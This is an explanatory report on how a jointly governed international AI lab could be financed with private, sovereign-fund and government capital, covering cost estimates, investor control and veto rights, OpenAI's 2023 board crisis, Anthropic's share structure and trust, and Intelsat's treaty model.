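# Private, Sovereign-Fund and Government Capital in an Intergovernmental AI Venture

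## Why would a joint AI lab need money from outside government?

A joint AI lab is an AI developer that several governments own or govern together under a treaty or similar agreement. Most proposals would have it build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. American and Chinese companies build those models today, and other governments worry about relying on them. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, according to the Brookings study *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the order.

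Governments have a sound economic reason to fund such a lab together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, likens training a model to writing a book, and running it for users to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten governments that split the cost evenly pay a tenth each. Each country can then pay for its own people's use. Whether the ten would still need outside money depends on the total cost and how much of it they are willing to borrow.

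### Kinds of money, and what they buy

A venture can raise money in five basic ways, including grants, equity and debt. A grant is money that the giver does not expect back, such as the contributions that member states make to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Equity is money that an investor pays in exchange for shares, or part-ownership. Shareholders have no repayment date and receive whatever remains after the venture has paid everyone else, which may be a great deal or nothing. Debt is a loan, which the venture must repay with interest whether or not it does well.

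Suppose a lab's computing centre costs 10 billion euros. Lenders supply 6 billion at 5 per cent interest and shareholders supply the other 4 billion. In a year when the centre earns 1 billion after running costs, the lenders collect 300 million and the shareholders can take 700 million, a return of 17.5 per cent. In a year when it earns 300 million, the lenders collect the same amount as before and the shareholders get nothing. (The example ignores repayment of the loan itself.)

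The two remaining instruments are guarantees and advance purchase commitments. A guarantee is a promise to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot. If a treasury guarantees the 6 billion, lenders will accept a lower interest rate. The treasury pays nothing while the centre prospers, but may owe the whole sum if the centre fails. An advance purchase commitment is a promise, made before a facility exists, to buy what it will produce. If public agencies sign contracts for 300 million euros of computing a year, the lenders can see where their interest will come from before construction starts. Brookings emphasises this instrument because EU public authorities already buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, works and services a year. Redirecting some of that spending needs no new tax or new common debt.

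Treasuries can use all five. Companies, pension funds and other private investors mostly buy shares or lend, and they expect a return that matches the risk. A sovereign wealth fund buys assets for the state that owns it. It invests much as a private fund does, but its owner may be a state that does not belong to the lab. A development bank, such as the European Investment Bank, is a state-owned or treaty-based bank that lends for public goals. Outside capital is money from anyone other than the member governments' budgets, so it includes money from these state-owned funds and banks as well as from private firms.

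Investors also acquire cash-flow rights, control rights, or both. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to a share of the venture's earnings, or of the proceeds if the owners sell it or wind it up. Control rights let the holder make or block decisions about what the venture does. An ordinary share usually carries both a claim on dividends and a vote, while a loan normally carries a claim on cash but no vote.

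### What the proposals would cost

In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that a European lab would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. Its largest computing cluster would require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. By about 2030, that cluster could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

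Abecassis, Barry and colleagues wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) for what they call AI bridge powers, countries with substantial talent and computing that cannot stay at the frontier alone. They set no total budget, but they project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about 0.5 billion dollars in 2025 to 6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from 3 billion to 20.6 billion. These figures are a minimum, because each covers a single run or cluster and a leading lab may undertake several such projects a year. The projections extrapolate past trends, and Abecassis and colleagues advise readers to treat them with caution.

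The highest and most recent itemised estimate comes from *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which priced a lab for the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could also join, at about 500 billion dollars over four years. Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, says the essay can be read either as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea is absurd, and predicts that no government will do it. Leicht describes the numbers as guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude. Comparing them with the 2024 budget shows where the money would go.

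| | Juijn and colleagues, three years | Leicht, four years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 400,000 (in 200,000 paired units) | about 3 million of the same generation |
| Chips, networking and buildings | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Energy, grid and operations | €2.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Rented computing in the meantime | none | $25 billion |
| Purchase of existing AI companies | none | $25 billion |
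| Access to other developers' AI agents | none | $3 billion |
| Payments to keep public support | none | $80 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | about $500 billion |

Hardware explains most of the gap between the two budgets. Juijn and colleagues wanted enough chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026, based on a 2024 estimate of what that would take, while Leicht allows for as much computing as one large American lab has now scheduled. Staff costs also differ, although both budgets plan for about 3,000 people. Juijn and colleagues assume an average of 500,000 euros a year per person, whereas Leicht assumes that recruits will want what American labs pay, in cash, plus compensation for the company shares they give up by leaving. The 80 billion dollars for public support would go on measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres, not on AI development.

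The split between hardware and other spending matters to lenders. Juijn and colleagues note that if the research disappoints, the lab can rent its chips to companies and universities. That gives a lender some security for the hardware, which makes up more than three quarters of their budget. This security shrinks quickly, though, because AI chips last four years on average, according to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's follow-up report. Salaries leave a lender nothing to seize, so grants or equity would have to cover them, along with most of Leicht's other items.

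### Who would pay

Juijn and colleagues propose private money largely because they see problems with the alternatives. They consider it unrealistic to shift 30 billion euros within the EU budget, and they expect new sources of EU revenue to come too slowly. Common borrowing by the member states could work, but lenders want a repayment plan, so the lab would have to be able to pay for itself. The remaining option is for the European Commission, the member states and companies to pool their money, with a large part possibly coming from the companies. They would accept company funding only after rigorous screening, since some firms might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed.

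In return, participants would hold something like shares. Juijn and colleagues sketch a system that favours small countries while still rewarding large contributions, with income from licences and paid access to models. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, say it would pay dividends from commercialised models and give participating companies and countries access to data sets and research. Under the plan in the follow-up report, data-centre operators and firms that need secure computing, such as drug or chip makers, could invest at the start, and others could fund individual programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property. But a board of national representatives would take the major decisions, with votes partly weighted by each country's investment, and companies would only advise.

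Petropoulos and colleagues would prefer the lab to be a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research that public and private partners finance together. Its board may decide to distribute profits to members, which suits outside investors, but some Joint Undertakings also give private partners seats on the board. This legal form does not by itself secure public control, so the founders would have to write that into the lab's own rules.

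Belfield gives companies a larger role. Belfield argues that American governments have refused to borrow trillions for clean energy and have instead used limited public money to attract private investment. Investors already expect a return from frontier AI, so Washington would probably rather bring private money into a joint project than replace it. Nationalising the leading companies would cost trillions at market prices or provoke a legal fight. The partnership would therefore let companies profit, and would start with an advance commitment to buy the next generation of AI chips. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting allies and companies. The partnership is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' contributions help determine how much technology they receive, which subcontracts their firms may bid for and how early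 they get the aircraft.

Leicht, by contrast, judges that all the coalition's venture capital markets together could not carry the project, so the treasuries must pay for most of the first four years. Some companies might contribute during that period in exchange for exclusive access or specially adapted models. The governments would own the lab, as European governments once owned much of the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell part of it to European investors once it succeeded. Rules against withdrawing equity early would keep members from defecting. Selling late would bring a higher price and let investors demand less, because the risk would have fallen, but it would leave the governments without investors' help in the years when they need it most.

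Abecassis and colleagues leave this question largely open in their memo. Members would contribute funding, computing capacity, data or staff, and receive licensing rights in proportion. The memo's authors hope to attract "responsible investment" but don't say on what terms, and they list the lab's freedom from pursuing short-term profit for shareholders as an advantage. Taking on outside shareholders, as the philosopher William MacAskill proposes in his "Intelsat for AGI", could put that advantage at risk.

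Belfield and Leicht disagree partly about membership. A lab that includes the United States can draw on the companies and funds that already finance frontier AI, while a lab designed to be independent of the United States gives up much of that money. Juijn and colleagues estimate that Europe's idle savings equal a third of the US economy, but Europe has few venture investors, and they are cautious. American venture funds supplied most of the money behind Mistral, the leading French AI company.

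### Could governments pay alone?

States have pooled money for scientific projects such as CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, the international fusion reactor. These are the usual inspirations for a "CERN for AI", but Belfield warns against relying on them as models because they have little military use and include rival states. The F-35 fighter programme is closer in both purpose and size. Belfield puts its initial cost at 400 billion dollars, comparable to a cluster for the largest training run the paper considers, and says the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

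European governments have also raised such sums together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, EU leaders agreed to borrow more than 700 billion euros jointly, which exceeds Leicht's budget. The 2024 proposal is far smaller, at about 10.5 billion euros a year, but it would still be a large expense in ordinary times, equal to roughly three quarters of the average yearly budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Governments could therefore raise the money, but getting them to agree to do so is difficult. Brookings estimates that even a narrower effort, in AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national instruments can plausibly provide only tens of billions. New common debt would probably face legal challenges, and raising revenue to service it would require unanimity among member states and national ratification.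 The EU must also begin repaying its pandemic debt in 2028.

A joint lab would have to keep pace with private spending. Brookings expects the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed 700 billion dollars in 2026. At that rate, the five companies would spend Juijn and colleagues' entire three-year budget in under three weeks. Leicht's figure of 125 billion dollars a year is less than a fifth of their total. As Leicht points out, the comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because much of the companies' spending serves billions of users, which a young lab would not have.

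Governments have so far agreed to something much smaller. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the French presidency values the first phase at more than 1 billion euros, of which private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have pledged 800 million over five years. The pledge combines cash, computing time and engineering help, but the launch announcement does not give the proportions. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. A consortium of the states will be the laboratory's shareholder. Companies supply most of the announced resources and the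 states keep ownership, so the combination is possible at this size, even for research whose commercial uses many investors find too distant.

Larger sums may come by other routes. The European Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI companies and projects, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The EU also plans to use public and private money to build AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres.

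### Falling costs

All these budgets might be too high, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, combined a common scale of model capability with data on training computation and found that reaching the same capability takes about one-sixth as much computation each year as the year before. At constant chip prices, a model that costs 1 billion dollars to train today would cost about 170 million in a year and 28 million in two.

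The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a much faster fall. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that matched an existing level of capability with the least computation yet, and estimated that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The range is wide and the method favours the most efficient models, but Epoch AI also found a fall. If governments wanted only the capabilities of today's best models, they could probably wait a few years and pay for them out of ordinary research budgets, which would largely remove the case for outside capital.

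The cost of the leading models has risen even as efficiency has improved. Abecassis and colleagues base their projections on a historical increase of 2.4 times a year in the cost of the most computation-heavy training runs. The leading developers have spent their efficiency savings on stronger models, so a lab that must keep up with them gains no ground from the same savings. Leicht adds that the published price of a final training run leaves out most of the computing a lab uses, which goes to experiments and, increasingly, to AI agents that do the lab's programming.

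The need for outside money therefore depends mainly on what the governments want the lab for. Leicht argues that a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier solves the wrong problem, because other countries can buy the best American models if the United States keeps selling access, and second-best models will not protect anyone if it stops. This is overstated, since a modest national model is useful in sensitive public services whatever Washington does, as Leicht partly concedes. But the argument explains why proposals that aim for the frontier do not shrink as training becomes cheaper. Falling costs reduce the sum the lab needs, but they also mean that a rival may be able to reproduce its best model a year later for a fraction of the price, and an outside investor who sees that risk will ask for a higher return.

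### Large sums and influence

A frontier lab would need more money than its governments have been willing to provide, which is why most of these proposals turn to outside funders. Needing so much also weakens the governments' negotiating position. A drug company that pays a few million euros towards one research programme may be content with a share of the patents and a place on an advisory panel, but a fund that governments ask for 50 billion can walk away, and the lab may be unable to replace it. Belfield expects allies and companies to stay out unless the terms on access and benefits are clear. In that design, the US government would formally make the decisions, but it would have to keep most participants reasonably content because they could withdraw.

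The governments would also want to keep control of the decisions that cost investors money. They may want to hold back a finished model until tests show it is safe, or to stay out of a profitable consumer market. An investor with cash-flow rights but no control rights would bear part of the cost of these choices without a say in them. Investors who foresee this will want a higher return, a contract that limits what the governments may do, or a vote.

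## Can investors fund a lab without controlling it?

A vote is only one way to influence a lab, and often not the most effective. Control covers three things that governments would need to guard separately. The right to decide lets its holder choose what the lab does, such as which model to train or whom to appoint as director. The right to block lets its holder stop a decision but not make one. Leverage is the power to make the people in charge give way without any formal right, usually by threatening to withhold something they need, such as money, chips or staff. A treaty can allocate the rights to decide and to block. Leverage depends on what the lab needs and who else can supply it, so the founders can limit it only by making the lab less dependent.

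### Which decisions can a minority investor block?

A typical venture fund, with perhaps a fifth of the shares, would have the following powers over the six kinds of decision that matter most in a joint lab.

| Decision | Example | Can the fund usually block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting a larger training run | No, but limits on borrowing may restrict the budget |
| Release | Holding back a finished model | No |
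| Security | Choosing who may copy the model | No |
| Sale of the technology | Giving one member state exclusive use of a model | Often |
| Change of mission | Leaving the consumer market for public services | Often |
| Winding up | Closing the lab | Usually |

These answers follow the model documents of the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for American venture funds. In a sale or closure, a company must pay its preferred shareholders before its ordinary shareholders. Under the model charter, it also needs the preferred shareholders' consent to merge, dissolve or change the charter against their interests. A companion agreement requires the approval of the director elected by the investors for matters such as dismissing executives, changing the main business, and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. Real deals vary because the parties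 negotiate every clause.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement before it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the forum writer loops, preferred shareholders elected one of its seven directors. Under earlier versions of its charter, matters listed in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board. Four votes out of seven are 57 per cent, so on a board of that size the investors' director could have blocked a bare majority on those matters.

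Investors therefore have little formal say over training, release and security, the decisions that bear most directly on safety, but their vetoes can still affect safety. A government that wants to reserve a dangerous model for its own defence researchers may need to license the technology outside the ordinary course of trade, which a veto could block. If the members decided to stop frontier development, investors could call that a change of business and try to veto it. A joint lab would have to exclude such cases from any veto it granted.

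### Decisions that no contract covers

Governments cannot settle everything in advance by writing a long contract, because nobody can list every future event and courts cannot verify many of those that occur. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made this argument in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Grossman and Hart call the power to make the decisions a contract leaves open "residual rights of control", and they define the owner of an asset as the person who holds those rights.

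Control matters because people invest according to what they expect to get out of later bargaining. Suppose a company could spend 1 billion euros adapting a data centre to a lab's needs. The work would bring in 1.6 billion, but only after a change of use that nobody can describe when the parties sign. If the governments have the right to decide on changes the contract doesn't cover, they can withhold consent until the company shares the proceeds. With an equal split, the company would receive 800 million and lose 200 million overall, so it never starts the work. If the company has that right, it keeps the whole 1.6 billion and builds, but the governments have no say even if the change turns out to matter for security. The governments could instead keep the right and pay the company at least 200 million at the outset to cover its loss.

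Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties need not describe future events. If they can foresee the possible gains and losses, they can agree on rules for making offers to each other later, and these rules can work as well as a complete contract. The objection is correct in theory, but the rules work only if the parties cannot renegotiate them and someone can enforce them. Contracts are hard to enforce against governments, which can change the law and are often immune from suit.

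Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied the theory of incomplete contracts to finance in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). They showed that it can be best for the entrepreneur to keep control while the company does well and for the investor to take over when results are poor. A secured loan works roughly this way, since the lender has no say until the borrower defaults.

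### What a vote is worth

Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg tested these ideas in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), using the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms had made in 119 companies. The contracts separately allocated cash-flow rights, board seats, votes and liquidation rights (claims on the proceeds if the company is sold or closed). The investors held about half of the cash-flow rights on average but a majority of board seats in only a quarter of cases. In most of the rest, neither they nor the founders had a majority.

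Many of the contracts also made these rights depend on performance. If a company did badly, the investors gained full control, and if it did very well, they kept their share of the proceeds but gave up most of their other rights. A joint lab could easily accept the first finding but could hardly accept this one, because governments would least want to hand over a lab's technology when the lab was in trouble. The companies were also young start-ups, mostly American, and the founders who held the remaining control would, unlike government ministers, get rich if the investors did.

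Investors who accept fewer votes usually want a lower price. Economists measure this discount by comparing share prices in companies that have issued two classes of share with similar dividends but different votes. In *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights and Control* (2003), Tatiana Nenova studied 661 such companies in 18 countries, using 1997 data. The votes needed for control were worth about 2 per cent of a company's market value in the United States, but more than a quarter in Italy and South Korea. Differences in law, its enforcement, takeover rules and company charters explained about two thirds of the variation. In *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales compared the price paid for 393 controlling stakes in 39 countries with the market price afterwards. Buyers paid an average premium of 14 per cent, and national averages ranged from minus 4 to plus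 65 per cent.

These premiums measure what a controller can take at other shareholders' expense, so they are large where the law protects shareholders badly. A joint lab could reduce the discount on its non-voting shares by accepting the jurisdiction of strong courts and having its accounts audited. If investors paid 10 per cent less for shares without votes, the lab would have to sell shares worth 11.1 billion euros at the voting-share price to raise 10 billion. The discount could be larger, because governments would keep control in order to put public purposes ahead of profit, which few of the controllers in these samples had promised to do.

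### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with the directors. The board had a full legal right to dismiss him, since the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary that built and sold the models. No investor had a seat on the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

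By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Investors were also pressing for his return. They had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, and the staff stood to lose that sale if the company collapsed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat.

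None of the people who reversed the decision had a right to block it. Microsoft's offer was especially effective because it made the employees' threat to leave credible. Few other companies had enough chips, money and access to OpenAI's technology for them to continue their work. Microsoft got what it wanted without a seat on the board. It later took a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

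The case is weaker evidence about safety decisions than it first appears. The directors gave the staff and the public little explanation, and so lost support they might have won. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. Directors who could show employees an alarming test result might have kept to their decision. But a joint lab would also depend on a few hundred specialists whom richer employers want to hire. Leicht's budget pays them in cash instead of company shares, which would at least remove their personal interest in a high share price.

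### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it added a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, with the number rising as time passes and the company raises more money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the company's outside lawyers, says the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three.

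The lawyers also described a safeguard for investors, which would let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees. The required majority would grow over time. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this safeguard might leave the trust unable to do anything that stockholders disliked, and that outsiders could not tell whether it did because Anthropic had not published the details.

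Some of those details became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic applied to sell shares on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share, which separate money from votes almost completely.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
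| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |

Buyers of Class A shares cannot outvote the founders. The founders' percentage of the votes stays the same however many shares Anthropic sells (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

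The trust is weaker than its majority on the board suggests. It cannot manage the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive except through the directors it elects. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run it, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", exempt from the rule. Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. In a dispute, the trust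 can count on three votes and the founders on three, and the founders could probably stop the trust from replacing the seventh director.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can also be ended if all seven co-founders agree and voting shareholders approve by majority vote. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a fight over delaying a model. Employees hold shares worth an estimated 232 billion dollars, and each founder's stake is worth more than 20 billion, so a delay that hurt the share price would lose them a lot of money. The trust has kept outside investors from taking control, but it leaves most of the remaining power with insiders whose wealth also depends on the share price.

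The amount Anthropic raised on these terms is more encouraging for a joint lab. NPR puts it at a record $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Investors will evidently put very large sums into a frontier lab they cannot control. But these investors knew that the founders would gain or lose alongside them. Governments holding the equivalent of Class F and Class T shares would have no such stake unless they also kept a large share of the profits.

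### Four hard cases

Suppose a sovereign wealth fund supplies 60 per cent of a lab's equity and takes only non-voting shares, while the member governments supply 40 per cent and hold every vote. If the governments delay a release that would have earned 1 billion euros, the fund bears 600 million of the loss and cannot prevent the delay. The governments keep control as long as the fund's shares stay non-voting. Anthropic's Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Under a similar rule, a buyer of the fund's whole stake would have 60 per cent of the votes. If the governments also held a special share with a fixed 50.1 per cent of the votes, the buyer would have 60 per cent of the remaining 49.9, or about 30 per cent. Non-voting shareholders may still be able to block some decisions. Delaware law, for example, lets a class of shareholders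 vote on charter changes that damage its rights.

A lender with strict conditions has no vote either, but may have more control than the fund. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave. Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi examined 3,720 agreements between banks and American public companies in *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2009), and found that 32 per cent explicitly limited capital spending. A lab's capital spending is mostly on chips, so a lender could use such a covenant to block a larger training run. If the lab breaks a covenant, the lender can demand the whole loan back at once, and will usually agree to wait only in return for concessions. Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts found in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008) that companies cut investment sharply after breaking a covenant. Governments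 can protect themselves by reserving the right to make the lab's missed payments or by guaranteeing the loan, but either puts the risk back on the treasuries that wanted to share it.

A lab's only chip supplier has power over it even without a contract. Penalties for late delivery help a little, but in a shortage the supplier may prefer to pay them and serve a better customer. Anthropic buys from several companies that also own part of it, including Google and Amazon, which hold non-voting shares. In December 2025, Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* reported that Microsoft would invest up to 5 billion dollars and the chip maker Nvidia up to 10 billion, while Anthropic would buy 30 billion dollars' worth of computing from Microsoft. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites commitments of 111 billion dollars to Google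 and 110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing.

Anthropic has several suppliers, so no single supplier can stop its work, although the fixed payments make it expensive to leave any of them. A joint lab that relied on American chips would face a further difficulty, because the US government can restrict what American companies sell without owning shares in them, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

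A funder whom the lab needs for its next round can demand changes to rules that the last round's investors accepted. Venture funds pay in stages to gain this leverage. A lab that spends 10 billion euros a year and has 8 billion in the bank must find more money within ten months, so it will find it hard to refuse a funder's conditions. Anthropic was in a far better position at the end of June 2026, when, according to thezvi, it still had about 131 billion of the 141 billion dollars it had raised.

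OpenAI may be more exposed. When it reorganised in October 2025, it reached an agreement with state attorneys general. Fortune (2026) quotes a scholar who expects that the company may ask them to modify that agreement if its structure makes it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable price. NPR reports that OpenAI has since delayed the listing. Governments could avoid this kind of pressure by making binding promises, before each training run, to fund the run and a year of operations after it. They would then have to commit much of the money they had hoped outside investors would supply.

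## What does Intelsat show about selling shares in a treaty organisation?

William MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" would let companies buy non-voting shares in a treaty organisation. Its model is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat sold its services, paid its members a return on their money and covered every continent by 1969. In 2001 its members turned it into a private company. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, treat Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology that matters both commercially and strategically. It is weaker evidence about outside capital, because as a treaty organisation it took capital only from its member governments and the telecommunications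 bodies they named. Private investors took part indirectly, by buying shares in the company that represented the United States.

### How members invested and what they earned

Intelsat began with two agreements, opened for signature in Washington in August 1964 and published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first and became its "Parties". Each government then either signed the second itself or named a public or private communications body to sign it. These "signatories" provided the money. Britain named its Postmaster General, West Germany its post office, and Japan a company, Kokusai Denshin Denwa. The signatories expected the satellites and control stations to cost 200 million dollars, and each agreed to pay a fixed percentage, called its quota. None had to pay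 more than its quota of that original estimate. If one refused to contribute to further costs, the others could pay in its place, which would raise their quotas and lower its own.

Intelsat's permanent arrangements came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). They made Intelsat a legal entity that owned the satellites itself, and required each signatory's investment share to match its share of the network's use. Under the accompanying Operating Agreement, which the legal archive Dipublico reproduces with *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), Intelsat added up every March what each signatory had paid in charges over the previous six months and reset the shares to match. Signatories whose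 share of the traffic had grown had to buy a larger stake, and those whose share had shrunk sold part of theirs.

Intelsat shares traded at book value, meaning the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts. If Intelsat's book value was 400 million dollars and a signatory's share of use rose from 5 to 6 per cent, it paid 4 million to the signatories whose shares had fallen. The price did not include expected future profits, so nobody could make a large gain by investing early. In venture capital, by contrast, most of the return comes from selling shares for more than they cost.

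Investors earned a yearly return, which the agreement called compensation for use of capital. Neither the 1964 nor the 1971 text fixed a percentage. The Operating Agreement required the Board of Governors to set the rate as close as possible to "the cost of money in the world markets", plus an allowance for risk. Revenue went first to running costs, then to operating reserves, then to the repayment of capital as the satellites depreciated, then to any sums owed to signatories that had left, and last to the return. If revenue fell short of running costs, the board could borrow or ask the signatories for more capital, so investors carried the risk of a bad year.

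Much of this return was circular, because the investors were also the customers. Suppose running costs were 60 million dollars a year, depreciation 50 million, and the return 10 per cent on 400 million, or 40 million, so that users paid 150 million in all. A signatory with 5 per cent of both the use and the capital would pay 7.5 million in charges and get back 4.5 million in depreciation and return, a net cost of 3 million. If the board doubled the rate of return, that signatory would pay 9.5 million and get back 6.5 million, still a net cost of 3 million. The rate mattered only to a signatory whose share of the capital differed from its share of the use, or to one that, like Comsat, passed the charges on to somebody else.

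### Comsat's private shareholders

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. American officials wanted a worldwide satellite system that would win influence in developing countries, and they feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that mainly served rich countries. MacAskill and Hadshar recount that Congress split Comsat's shares equally between communications carriers and the general public. Six of the fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the President appointed three. The share sale raised 200 million dollars, about 2 billion in today's money, and investors applied for more shares than were available.

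Comsat's quota in 1964 was 61 per cent of the estimated cost, or 122 million dollars, so the share sale more than covered the American contribution. But taxpayers had paid for some of the riskiest work before Comsat's investors came in. The Pentagon and NASA had developed much of the early satellite technology. The US government also controlled the launch rockets, and both Intelsat agreements left the cost of developing them out of the shared costs.

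Comsat's shareholders also had several sources of income. Comsat received its share of Intelsat's return on capital, and Intelsat paid it to manage the system until the organisation's own staff took over in the 1970s. According to *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (1988), by the RAND economist Leland Johnson, Comsat was also the only supplier of Intelsat circuits to American carriers. American telephone companies had nowhere else to buy international satellite links, so they paid most of the return that Comsat's shareholders received.

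The arrangement separated money from control less neatly than MacAskill's plan would. Comsat, the American signatory, cast the largest block of votes in an intergovernmental body, although twelve of its fifteen directors were privately chosen. The treaty left the relationship between a government and its chosen signatory to national law, and in the United States the 1962 Act let the President supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies. A joint lab could raise private money in the same way, with each member government setting up an investment company and instructing it how to vote. The partners would then have to trust that each government's legislation gave it the power to instruct its company, and that a later parliament would not repeal that legislation.

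The carriers' half of Comsat also created a conflict of interest. In the late 1980s, AT&T and the foreign companies at the other end of its calls accounted for about 40 per cent of Intelsat's full-time circuits, but AT&T also owned undersea cables that competed with satellites. Johnson describes a long argument over whether AT&T favoured its cables, which led the American regulator to limit how carriers divided their traffic between cables and satellites. A cloud company with shares in a joint lab and a rival model of its own would present the lab's members with a similar conflict.

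### Votes in 1964 and 1973

Under the 1964 agreement, a signatory's votes on the governing committee equalled its quota. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1 per cent, but the annex in the UK Treaty Series lists 61.0, and the other eighteen quotas add up to exactly 39. New members could take up to 17 per cent between them, which would reduce the existing quotas in proportion. The American share could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). If it had started at 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9, and the United States would have lost its majority.

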